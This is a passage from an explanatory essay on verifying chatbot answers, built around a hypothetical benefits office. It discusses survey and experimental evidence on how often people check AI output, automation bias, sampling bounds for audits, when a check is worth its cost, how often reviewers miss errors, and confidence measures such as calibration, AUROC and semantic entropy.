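People report checking much more than this. Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 people, most of them students and daily chatbot users. Of these, 67.3% agreed that they double-check a chatbot's information before acting on it. 68.0% said they always verify factual content, 51.6% numbers and 36.6% creative ideas.

Pyae also tested the common assumption that people who trust a chatbot more check it less. The correlation between trust and checking was 0.01, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Given the sample size, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.17. After Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation was −0.12, so people who trust a chatbot more may still check it slightly less. The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, which makes a weak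 link easy to miss. But trusting a chatbot is compatible with checking it.

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports an earlier online survey of 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 38% said they always verify what they receive, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Some of those who said they always verify admitted elsewhere in the survey that they relied uncritically on AI summaries. Another respondent wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". Someone following that rule would not check the £150, because nothing about it seems wrong or unclear.

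Survey results conflict. Ryser and colleagues cite a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. The surveys used different questions, and these employees may only have meant that they had done so at some point.

Self-reported and observed rates of checking may differ because they measure different things. Suppose someone asks a chatbot 20 questions a day, acts on three of the answers and checks those three. She can truthfully say that she always checks before acting, although she has checked only 15% of the answers.

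People are also probably more likely to remember looking up the dose of a medicine than accepting a shop's opening hours without checking. If Levine is right that doubt usually doesn't come to mind, even honest respondents will overlook most of the times they didn't check.

A survey about checking also prompts people to ask whether an AI's answer might be wrong, which they seldom do on their own. *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* makes a similar point about experiments on lying, in which asking participants about honesty brings deception to mind. Something similar happened when Ryser and colleagues showed their respondents an example of a made-up answer. One respondent wrote that every answer they had ever received from AI now made them feel insecure. That person's report of how carefully they check is unlikely to reflect what they did before the survey.

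Researchers can avoid some of these problems by recording what people do outside the chat. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help while a browser extension logged the pages they visited. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. It might name the Anopheles mosquito, instead of the Champawat tigress, as the single man-eating animal responsible for the most deaths.

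Some participants looked up every answer and others looked up none. Their existing views of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, explained this better than any feature of the answer. That conflicts with Pyae's result. The logs are better evidence of behaviour than a survey question, but trivia questions that paid £0.10 each gave participants little reason to be selective about what they checked. Someone who leaves a doubtful claim about a tigress unchecked may still look up an earnings limit before taking a job.

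Participants who consulted a second AI system tended to give more correct answers, while those who searched the web did not. This is only weak evidence against Magnus's view that asking another chatbot helps little, because the researchers themselves chose which wrong answers to use, and a second system was not especially likely to repeat them. If an AI system had made the mistakes itself, a second system trained on similar text could well have made them too.

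### Showing uncertainty, sources and explanations

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether showing people where a system is unsure makes them check the right things. The study had 192 participants in the United States, none of them in medical jobs. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of answers from the model gpt-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants could click links in the answer or search the web in a panel on the same screen.

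Everyone saw the same answers, but the display differed between four groups of 48. A comparison group saw no information about uncertainty. A second group saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw individual words shaded red, with darker shading where the model was less certain.

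Shading the words made people agree with the AI more often, in 73.0% of cases compared with 67.4% in the comparison group. The diagram left agreement almost unchanged but reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% in the comparison group, and searched the web for 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. No display made a reliable difference to accuracy. The comparison group got 65.7% right, and the other groups got between 61.7% and 64.8%.

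Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram to judge the answer and felt less need to look elsewhere. Relying on the diagram would save time if the scores were accurate, but it is risky if they aren't. The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences, because the displays also differed in their graphics and in how the researchers obtained the scores. An office that plans to shade doubtful figures in red should first test whether the shading makes claimants more or less careful.

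Small changes in wording can also matter. In an earlier experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues cite, "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, while "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well.

Sources help people judge an answer only if they open them. *Lighthouse* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding citations to a chatbot's answers raised trust significantly, even when the citations were random. Ryser and colleagues, summarizing earlier research, report that trust typically falls once people check the references and find them inaccurate. The link to paragraph 14.3 may therefore reassure a claimant who never opens it, whatever the paragraph contains.

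Explanations carry a similar risk, because a bad one can be as persuasive as a good one to someone who doesn't know the subject. Yazan and colleagues describe an experiment by Si and others (2024) in which people judged factual claims with help from either ChatGPT or Wikipedia passages. Those with ChatGPT were faster and about as accurate overall, but they did worse when its explanation was wrong.

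### A friendlier chatbot

Tone affects whether people believe an AI system, though it is not evidence of accuracy. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people, who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. People found the more conversational version more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

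Liao and Sundar also varied the means of checking. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to press a verification button before going on, some could press one if they wished, and the rest had neither icon nor button. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those who had the choice did so.

These results support giving people something to do over something to read. But people who press an optional button may already have doubts, so the button may not have caused all of the difference. The information was also always false, so the experiment can't show whether the buttons would have made people doubt correct answers too.

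Yazan and colleagues also compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one, and in their study both gave some right and some wrong answers. When the answer was wrong, participants agreed with the warm chatbot more often than with the neutral one. This is a reason for a benefits office to give its chatbot a neutral style, although a claimant who finds it cold may stop using it and ask a less reliable chatbot instead.

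### Automation bias and approving an agent's actions

People deferred to machines long before chatbots existed. In the 1990s, psychologists studying aircraft cockpits, including Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, described crews missing problems that the automation had not flagged, or following its wrong advice even though other instruments contradicted it. They called this automation bias. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) defines it as operators' tendency to defer too much to a machine's output, even when they have conflicting information.

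Automation bias is more worrying than the truth default because it can persist despite contrary evidence. A claimant who accepts £150 has seen nothing to contradict it, but a pilot who acts on a false alarm despite a normal gauge reading had a visible reason for doubt. People who use a chatbot on their phones also usually lack the training, standard procedures and certified equipment that help industrial operators keep their trust in line with what the machine can do.

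The problem takes a new form with AI agents, which carry out actions such as changing files or sending messages. Many ask a person for permission first. In Pyae's survey, 67.3% of respondents said they prefer to confirm or approve a chatbot's actions before it does anything automatically. This preference doesn't show whether they would still read the requests carefully after approving a hundred of them.

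Logs of approvals would be better evidence, but an approval rate alone can mislead. Suppose an agent at the benefits office proposes 1,000 changes to claimants' records and 20 of them are wrong. A caseworker who reads them all and rejects only the 20 errors approves 98%, just two percentage points less than a colleague who approves everything without reading it. If approvals rise with experience, the caseworkers may have learned that the agent is reliable, or they may have stopped checking. The office could find out by adding a few deliberately wrong proposals, blocked from taking effect, and counting how many the caseworkers approve.

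## How many checks support a default, and which answers to check

Planting errors shows how well caseworkers check. To learn how often the system is wrong, staff have to compare its answers with the handbook, and they have time to check only a small share of the 10,000 answers it sends each month.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose staff compare 300 randomly chosen answers with the handbook and find no errors. A system that is occasionally wrong could still pass all 300 checks by luck. If the error rate is p, each answer has a 1 − p chance of being right, and the chance that n answers are all right is (1 − p)^n. For 300 answers, that chance is about 0.2% if the error rate is 2%, and 22% if it is 0.5%. The result is therefore strong evidence against a 2% error rate but only weak evidence against a 0.5% one.

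Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest error rate that a clean sample leaves plausible, or the zero-failure bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 clean checks, the bound is 0.99%. The bound for n clean checks is approximately 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| Checks, all clean | Highest plausible error rate (95% confidence) | Wrong answers a month at that rate |
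|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.3% | 2,830 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 149 | 2.0% | 199 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |

So 149 clean checks would support the office's assumption that at most 2% of answers contain an error that matters. Demonstrating a much lower error rate takes many more checks. The last row comes from *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the bound for software that flags AI-written text and must rarely flag a human author.

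The 95% means that if the office repeated the audit many times, the bound would be at or above the true error rate at least 95% of the time. The probability that this system's error rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on how likely various error rates seemed before the audit.

Staff will usually find some errors. If 6 of the 300 answers are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. If the true rate were 0.7%, there would be only a 2.5% chance of finding six or more errors, and if it were 4.3%, there would be the same chance of finding six or fewer. The office could therefore be sending out between 70 and 430 wrong answers a month. Finding an error rate of exactly 2% in the trial doesn't support the claim that the true rate is at most 2%.

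With 300 checks, staff can support that claim only if they find no more than one error. Even a good system that is wrong 1% of the time would pass this test only about a fifth of the time. With 1,000 checks, staff could find up to 12 errors and still support the claim, and the same system would pass about 79% of the time.

These figures hold only if staff choose the answers at random and decide how many to check before they start. Staff who restart the count after every error will eventually get 149 clean answers in a row from a system that is wrong 3% of the time. The checks also have to be independent. If staff pick 60 conversations and mark five answers in each, a misunderstanding early in a conversation can spoil all five, so they learn less than they would from 300 answers in separate conversations. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model draft 140 short financial briefs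 and found no errors, which puts the error rate below 2.1%. He calls 140 a generous count because the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings.

### Small groups inside a good average

Suppose 3% of the office's questions concern disability rules. A random sample of 300 answers will contain about nine of them, and if all nine are correct, that only shows that the error rate for disability questions is below about 28%. At that rate, 85 of the month's 300 disability answers would be wrong. Those errors would add less than one percentage point to the overall error rate, so even 300 clean checks don't rule out an error rate that high for disability questions.

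The office can avoid this with stratified sampling, in which staff sort the questions by topic and draw a fixed number at random from each. To show that at most 2% of disability answers are wrong, they would need to check 149 of them and find no errors. That is about half the disability questions that arrive in a month. For a limit of 5%, they would need to check 59.

When staff sample by group, they need to weight each group's error rate by its share of real questions to work out the overall rate. Suppose they check 150 disability answers and find 12 errors (8%), then check 150 other answers and find 3 (2%). Counting all 15 errors in 300 checks gives 5%, which is far too high because disability questions make up half the sample but only 3% of real questions. The weighted rate is 3% × 8% + 97% × 2%, or about 2.2%.

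Checking the same number of answers from every group makes the estimate of overall accuracy less precise than checking each group in proportion to its size. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) estimates how often the model GPT-5.5 is right on a large set of exam questions, using 200 human checks spread across answers grouped by the model's confidence. The estimate was typically off by 4.56 percentage points when each group received the same number of checks, and by 2.46 when larger groups received proportionally more. A plain random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points, so even proportional grouping improved the overall estimate only slightly, and an office's main reason to sample by group is to learn about the individual groups.

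Testing more groups creates more chances to be wrong. If the office tests ten topics at 95% confidence each, there is up to a 40% chance that at least one topic has a higher error rate than its bound. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) divides the permitted 5% among the groups, which leaves 0.5% for each of ten. To show an error rate of at most 2% in every topic, the office would then need 263 clean checks per topic, or 2,630 in total. Few offices could do that many checks, so it makes sense to set strict limits only for the topics where errors do the most harm.

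### Choosing the comparison class

Sampling by group depends on choosing the right groups, but the claimant's question about her weekend job belongs to several. The office may have checked hundreds of answers about benefits in general and none about housing supplement claimants under 25 with weekend jobs. It can then calculate a precise error rate for benefits answers, but that rate may not apply to her question. A narrower group would fit her question better but may contain no checked answers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it has no general solution.

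The way a question is asked can affect a system's accuracy as much as its topic does. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, studied a chatbot built for caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. The chatbot answered 85% of 89 multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 76% of the same questions in open-ended form. With so few questions, the size of the gap is uncertain. But claimants don't ask multiple-choice questions, so an office that used them to test its system could seriously underestimate its errors.

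Gosciak and colleagues also found that caseworkers did worse on questions whose answer depended on the client's circumstances, such as age or disability. Although this finding was about people, it suggests that the office could also divide questions for a model into those with one answer for everybody, such as opening hours, and those whose answer depends on who is asking.

Staff should choose the groups before they see the results. Lijo gives an example in which an AI system is right 80% of the time on every task. Someone checks ten drafts per task and labels a task "reliable" if at least nine are right. By luck alone, 37.6% of the tasks earn the label, and the drafts checked for those tasks are right 93% of the time. Anyone who relied on that figure would expect 93% of later drafts on those tasks to be right, but only 80% would be. If staff want to use the data to find groups where the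 system does well, they can choose the groups using half the checks and measure their error rates with the other half.

When an answer belongs to several groups with different error rates, a cautious rule is to use the rate for the narrowest group with enough checks to estimate one. For the claimant's question, that group is probably answers about earnings, which had an error rate of 11% in the earlier example.

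### When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if the expected saving is more than the cost:

chance of error × chance the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Dividing both sides by the catch rate and the loss gives the error rate above which checking pays:

threshold = cost ÷ (catch rate × loss avoided)

Say a check costs £5 and catches 80% of errors. If catching an error avoids a £400 loss, the check is worth its cost when the chance of error is above 5 ÷ (0.8 × 400), or about 1.6%. For a £50 loss, the threshold is 12.5%. So an answer with a 5% chance of being wrong is worth checking if £400 is at stake, but not if £50 is.

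A check usually avoids only part of the loss from an error, because someone has to correct the error and the claimant may already have acted on the answer. Checking before the answer goes out avoids more of the loss but makes the claimant wait. The office also has to decide whose losses count. If it ignores the harm an overpayment does to a claimant who has already spent the money, its threshold for checking will be too high.

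The rule favours checking all 10,000 answers if staff apply it to the average answer, but only the 1,000 earnings answers if they apply it to each group separately. At a 2% error rate and a £400 loss, a check costs £5 and saves £6.40 on average, so checking every answer would be worth the £50,000 cost. In the earlier example, however, 1% of the 9,000 routine answers and 11% of the earnings answers were wrong, so a check saves an average of £3.20 on a routine answer and £35.20 on an earnings answer. If staff check only the earnings answers, they spend £5,000 to avoid £35,200 in losses, and the number of wrong answers claimants receive falls from 200 to 112.

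The threshold also determines how much evidence the office needs before it stops checking a kind of answer. With £400 at stake, staff have to show that the error rate is below 1.6%, which takes 191 checks with no errors, compared with 23 when £50 is at stake.

The same reasoning applies to a more thorough check. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives a rule that the extra cost must be no more than the loss from an error multiplied by the chance of an error and the increase in the catch rate. Suppose a caseworker could spend £15 instead of £5 on a check and catch 95% of errors instead of 80%. For an earnings answer, the extra £10 would avoid an average loss of £6.60 (11% × 15% × £400), so the cheaper check is better. If the loss from an error were £1,000, the extra £10 would avoid an average loss of £16.50, and the thorough check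 would be worth it.

That model also includes errors that a check cannot catch because they arise after it. For example, staff could confirm that the search program found the right handbook passage, but the AI system might still misread it. If most errors are misreadings, even a perfect check of the passages will leave most errors in place.

A wrong estimate of the error rate can make the rule harmful. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer (the model Claude Sonnet 5.5) that could look up figures in company filings to check financial briefs. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures in a brief was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The actual rate was 30%. When Lijo gave the reviewer that rate, it made lookups for all 40 briefs, and none of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When he gave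 it a rate of 3%, it made no lookups for 29 of the 40, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. The reviewer's arithmetic was reasonable, and the failure came from the incorrect rate. This was one AI model following instructions, so people may behave differently.

Underestimating the error rate also loses more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's mathematical model of checking, when finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, someone who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value can lose up to 33.5 minutes per task, mostly to errors that surface later. Someone who thinks it is ten times its true value wastes about 7 minutes. When the office is unsure of an error rate, it should use a figure near the top of the interval.

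Staff often don't have time to check every answer, so they have to choose which to check first. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) considers groups of AI models that vote on an answer. When the number of checks is fixed, the best policy based on the closeness of the vote is to start where a check reduces the expected error most, which may not be where the answers are most likely to be wrong. Suppose 10% of answers about exceptions are wrong and reviewers catch 30% of those errors, while 5% of answers about payment dates are wrong and reviewers catch 90%. A hundred checks would then catch an average of 3 errors about exceptions or 4.5 about dates. If both kinds of error cause equal losses, staff should start with the dates and look for a better way to check the exceptions.

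### Why some checks must stay random

Once the office knows that earnings questions cause most of the errors, staff may want to check only those answers. Suppose they do, and 10% of the disability answers are also wrong. Nobody checks those, so the office records only earnings errors, and earnings questions appear to be the whole problem. If software then uses these records to choose which answers to check, it will keep choosing the ones about earnings.

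To avoid this, every answer needs some chance of being in a random sample. SNAP works this way. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) explains that each state draws a random sample of households every month, and auditors investigate each case in detail. The federal government uses the results to estimate the state's payment error rate. Many states also use statistical models to pick risky cases for review.

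The random sample makes it possible to target risky cases. Chohlas-Wood trained a risk model on audit records from 2022 and 2023 and tested it on records from 2024. If auditors had investigated only cases that already looked risky, the records would not show which of the other cases contain errors, so nobody could have trained the model to find those errors or tested whether it missed them.

His simulation also shows that a targeting method can miss some kinds of error. It compares the risk model with a hypothetical AI system that reads the case documents and flags possible mistakes. The AI system could detect a caseworker's typing error, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Of the 27 states and other jurisdictions with error rates high enough to trigger financial penalties, 19 fell below the limit in the simulation with AI flags alone, and 26 with flags and risk scores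 together. These results assume, among other things, that reviewers correct 80% of the flagged errors they look at and that an ordinary check of one part of a case has a 50% chance of success. Nobody has yet shown that an AI system can flag SNAP errors this well.

If staff already check every earnings answer, they can draw the random sample from the other 9,000. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* shows that sampling only the cases that targeted checks leave out takes fewer checks, because none go to cases that someone will examine anyway. If staff check 300 of the remaining answers at random and find no errors, they can conclude that the 9,000 contain at most about 90 errors a month.

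### Time and attention

The time a check takes varies widely with the task. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people needed just under a minute to check one figure against a table. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced caseworkers took under 5 minutes to check a SNAP case for income errors alone and about 7.5 minutes for a broader check. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes from conversations, reports that clinicians in a simulation took 4.5 minutes on average to edit each draft.

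At 5 minutes each, checking all 10,000 answers would take 833 hours a month, which is more than five full-time jobs. A random sample of 300 would take 25 hours. The office could have another AI model do the marking, but that model's errors would affect the results.

Checking can use up much of the time that AI saves. Lijo examines GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. If an expert reviews every output, GPT-5 can make the work at most 3.6 times faster, even if nothing needs fixing. In the study by Gosciak and colleagues, a chatbot's suggestions made caseworkers more accurate on average but saved almost no time. Caseworkers who saw a suggestion took 37 seconds per question, and those who didn't took 38.

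Two systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At the benefits office, that 9.6-point difference in review would mean 960 more checks a month. An office choosing between systems should therefore compare how much review each one needs as well as how accurate it is.

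People also find it harder to stay attentive when errors are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that a more accurate system can be more expensive to check, because human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare errors. It cites Bastani and Cachon's finding that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate. A lower error rate may not mean fewer errors. If the office's system had half the error rate but received three times as many questions, wrong answers would rise from 200 to 300 a month.

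Making checks easier may help more than making the system more accurate. In Lijo's model, a worker who knows the error rate checks less carefully as the system improves, so the share of outputs that go out with an error stays the same until the system is good enough to need no checking. Easier checks reduce that share. The exact result depends on how the chance of finding an error grows with time spent checking, and it no longer holds under some of the alternatives he tried. Still, a link that opens the handbook at the right paragraph is easy to add and would help both staff and claimants.

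### Errors that reviewers miss

Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. People caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits and about 77% of those with a figure from the wrong year or category in the table, but only 31% of those that required understanding a reporting rule.

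At the benefits office, £150 instead of £120 is a digit error that anyone can find by opening the handbook. An answer that gives the right general limit but omits an exception for people under 25 is more like the errors that 69% of reviewers missed. Caseworkers would probably do better than those reviewers, who were people paid online for a short task, because caseworkers know the rules better. But they may well still miss the second kind of error more often than the first.

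Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for the most accurate participants made no meaningful difference. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections. Their overall accuracy did not suffer, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. An office that requires a long form for every error should expect staff to report fewer errors.

Reading an answer without looking anything up is a particularly weak check. Gosciak and colleagues gave 125 caseworkers difficult questions about SNAP and asked them not to use outside sources. On questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those who saw no suggestion were right 38% of the time, and a wrong suggestion lowered this by 18 percentage points. On the easy questions, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two-thirds, though there were only four such questions. Caseworkers' impressions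 of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04).

Sources help reviewers but can also mislead them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin diseases, then see an AI system's answer with citations and decide whether to change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when physicians started with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. These numbers are small, but the gap is large, and the average improvement doesn't show it.

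People can also run the wrong check. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote programs, some of which had defects that caused no visible failure. Participants often missed these defects while feeling very confident. Many had run only general checks that could not reveal the problem, and some misread evidence of it. Better displays may not solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, designed a screen that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

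Review can still work well. *For the record* cites a study in which human review of speech-recognition notes reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It also warns that omissions may be especially hard to spot, since the reviewer has to notice what is missing. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one of 50 AI drafts described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the invented treatment, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

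These misses also weaken the conclusions from a clean sample, because reviewers count any error they overlook as a correct answer. To correct for this, the office can divide the zero-failure bound by the catch rate. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, 300 checks that find no errors put the error rate below about 1.2% instead of 1%. If they catch 31%, the bound is 3.2%, and the sample no longer supports the 2% assumption. The office can estimate the catch rate by planting errors, though Lijo cautions that these may be easier to find than natural ones.

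Random checks deserve more care than targeted ones because staff use them to draw conclusions about thousands of answers that nobody reads. SNAP auditors interview households in the random sample again and collect new information, while a targeted review can take five minutes. At the benefits office, a caseworker could answer each sampled question from the handbook before she sees the system's answer. The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, yet many abandoned a correct answer when they saw a citation. A second caseworker should therefore decide which answer is right without knowing which one came from the AI.

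## Using the model's own confidence to decide what to check

Staff at the benefits office have so far chosen their targeted checks by topic, which treats all 1,000 earnings answers alike even though some are probably far more likely to be wrong than others. A confidence score, a number meant to show how likely an answer is to be right, could help staff tell them apart. Most language models will supply one on request. But a score can match the real error rates closely (good calibration) and still be no help in choosing what to check, because it doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones (poor discrimination). Staff therefore need to measure calibration and discrimination separately.

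### Calibration and discrimination

When a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Staff sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that are right, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers × |share right − average confidence|)

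Suppose the office's model states 99% confidence in 9,000 of the month's answers and 95% in the other 1,000. If 90 of the first group are wrong, that group is right 99% of the time, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. If 110 of the second group are wrong, that group is right 89% of the time, a gap of 0.06. The calibration error weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, so it is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.06, or 0.006.

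Staff can also use the score to choose which answers to check. If they check only the 1,000 answers scored at 95%, they cover 110 of the 200 errors (55%) with 10% of the work of checking every answer. A random sample of 1,000 answers would contain about 20 errors.

Now suppose the model gives 98% confidence for every answer. Its calibration error is zero because 98% of its answers are right, but no answer stands out as worth checking. The model's confidence lacks discrimination, which researchers often measure with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

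The Brier score reflects both properties. It is the average squared distance between confidence and result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − result)²

Lower is better. A right answer at 95% adds 0.0025 to the total, and a wrong one adds 0.9025.

| | 99% or 95%, depending on the answer | 98% every time |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.006 | 0 |
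| Brier score | 0.0191 | 0.0196 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Errors found in 1,000 checks, least confident first | 110 | about 20 |

An office that compared the two models on calibration error alone would choose the worse one. The Brier scores favour the better model, but only slightly, because the 200 confident mistakes make up nearly all of each model's total.

Researchers disagree about whether calibration matters more than the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, consider AUROC harder to interpret and less useful in deployment, since it doesn't measure whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, argue that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for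 deciding which answers to accept. A model that gave every right answer 60% confidence and every wrong one 59% would be badly calibrated but would separate them perfectly.

Both seem right about different uses. Staff need only discrimination to rank answers, but they also need calibration to compare the chance of error with the cost of a check. When £100 is at stake, the office's cost rule favours a check if the chance of error is above 6.25%. The model's 95% confidence implies a 5% chance of error, so staff would skip the check, even though the actual chance is 11%.

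Poor calibration is easier to repair than confidence that never varies. Once staff have marked enough answers, they can read "95%" as "89%", but if a model gives 98% every time, no similar adjustment will help them choose which answers to check.

### Where the number comes from

The most direct evidence of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to each piece of text as it writes. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer, but this makes long answers look less certain than short ones, so researchers often use an average that corrects for length.

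A length-corrected average can hide a low probability for the one piece that matters. Suppose an answer has ten pieces. Nine are routine words with a probability of 99% each, and the tenth is "£150", with a probability of 40%. The average is 90%. Staff would do better to look at the probability of the figure alone, but many suppliers of commercial models don't disclose these probabilities. The probabilities also depend on phrasing. A model that is certain about the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

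Asking the model to state its confidence is simpler, because it works with any model and takes only one response. But the model generates the stated confidence as text, by the same process as the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that stated confidence is sensitive to the wording of the request, and that a model's internal probabilities can be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. They also cite work in which models were significantly more confident in an answer when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as the user's. An office that asks a model to rate an answer might therefore get a more cautious rating by presenting the answer as somebody else's.

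A third approach is to ask the same question several times and see how much the answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, had a model answer each question ten times. Software then grouped the answers by meaning, placing two in the same group if each implied the other. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

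semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of p × ln p)

Here p is a group's share of the answers. If all ten answers give £150, the entropy is zero. If seven give £150, two give £120 and one gives £180, it is 0.80. If all ten answers differ, it is 2.30, the maximum. The full method also uses the model's probabilities, but this simpler version performed about as well.

Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for picking out wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording and 0.698 for a method that used the model's own probability that its answer was true. The models tested, such as Llama 2, are several generations old, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

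Checking longer answers takes more steps. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had software split each text into single claims, generate questions that each claim might answer, and collect three new answers to each question. The software can also make mistakes when it groups answers by meaning. In one example, it treated "1 October 1998" and "1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged a correct date.

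The office would need 100,000 extra responses a month if it generated ten for each answer. That could still be much cheaper than having caseworkers read more answers.

### Errors that a model repeats

Semantic entropy can only detect errors that vary between responses to the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues call these confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick each word. They say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) describes the same weakness in SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that also compares several responses.

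*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same in every repeated sample, with 15 samples in its tests. Even after 15 identical answers, the model might still give a different one up to 18% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for 15 clean checks. But anyone who saw the same limit 15 times would probably assume it was right.

If the office's system still holds last year's handbook, the search program will keep finding the old paragraph 14.3 and the model will keep reading £150 from it. The semantic entropy will be zero. The other methods are unlikely to help either. Repeated sampling draws on the model's own probabilities, so an answer that comes up every time is one to which the model gives a high probability. Its stated confidence could in principle be lower, but nothing in the text it receives suggests that the handbook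 is out of date. (Changing the question's wording may expose some of these errors, though probably not this one.)

How much this matters depends on what share of errors are consistent. The tests by Farquhar and colleagues counted every kind of mistake, and semantic entropy still did better than the alternatives, which suggests that arbitrary errors were common in those models. Arbitrary errors may make up a smaller share now, because a model that has learned more facts and can search for others needs to guess less often, while outdated sources and misunderstood rules still cause consistent errors.

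Low confidence can therefore justify extra checks, but the office still needs its random sample because high confidence is a poor reason to stop checking.

### How well stated confidence works in practice

An office that wants to know a model's calibration probably won't find it in the developer's documentation. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the technical reports and model cards for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For every family, the developer gave results on dozens of tests but did not report calibration. OpenAI reported calibration for GPT-4 in 2023 but left it out of its later reports.

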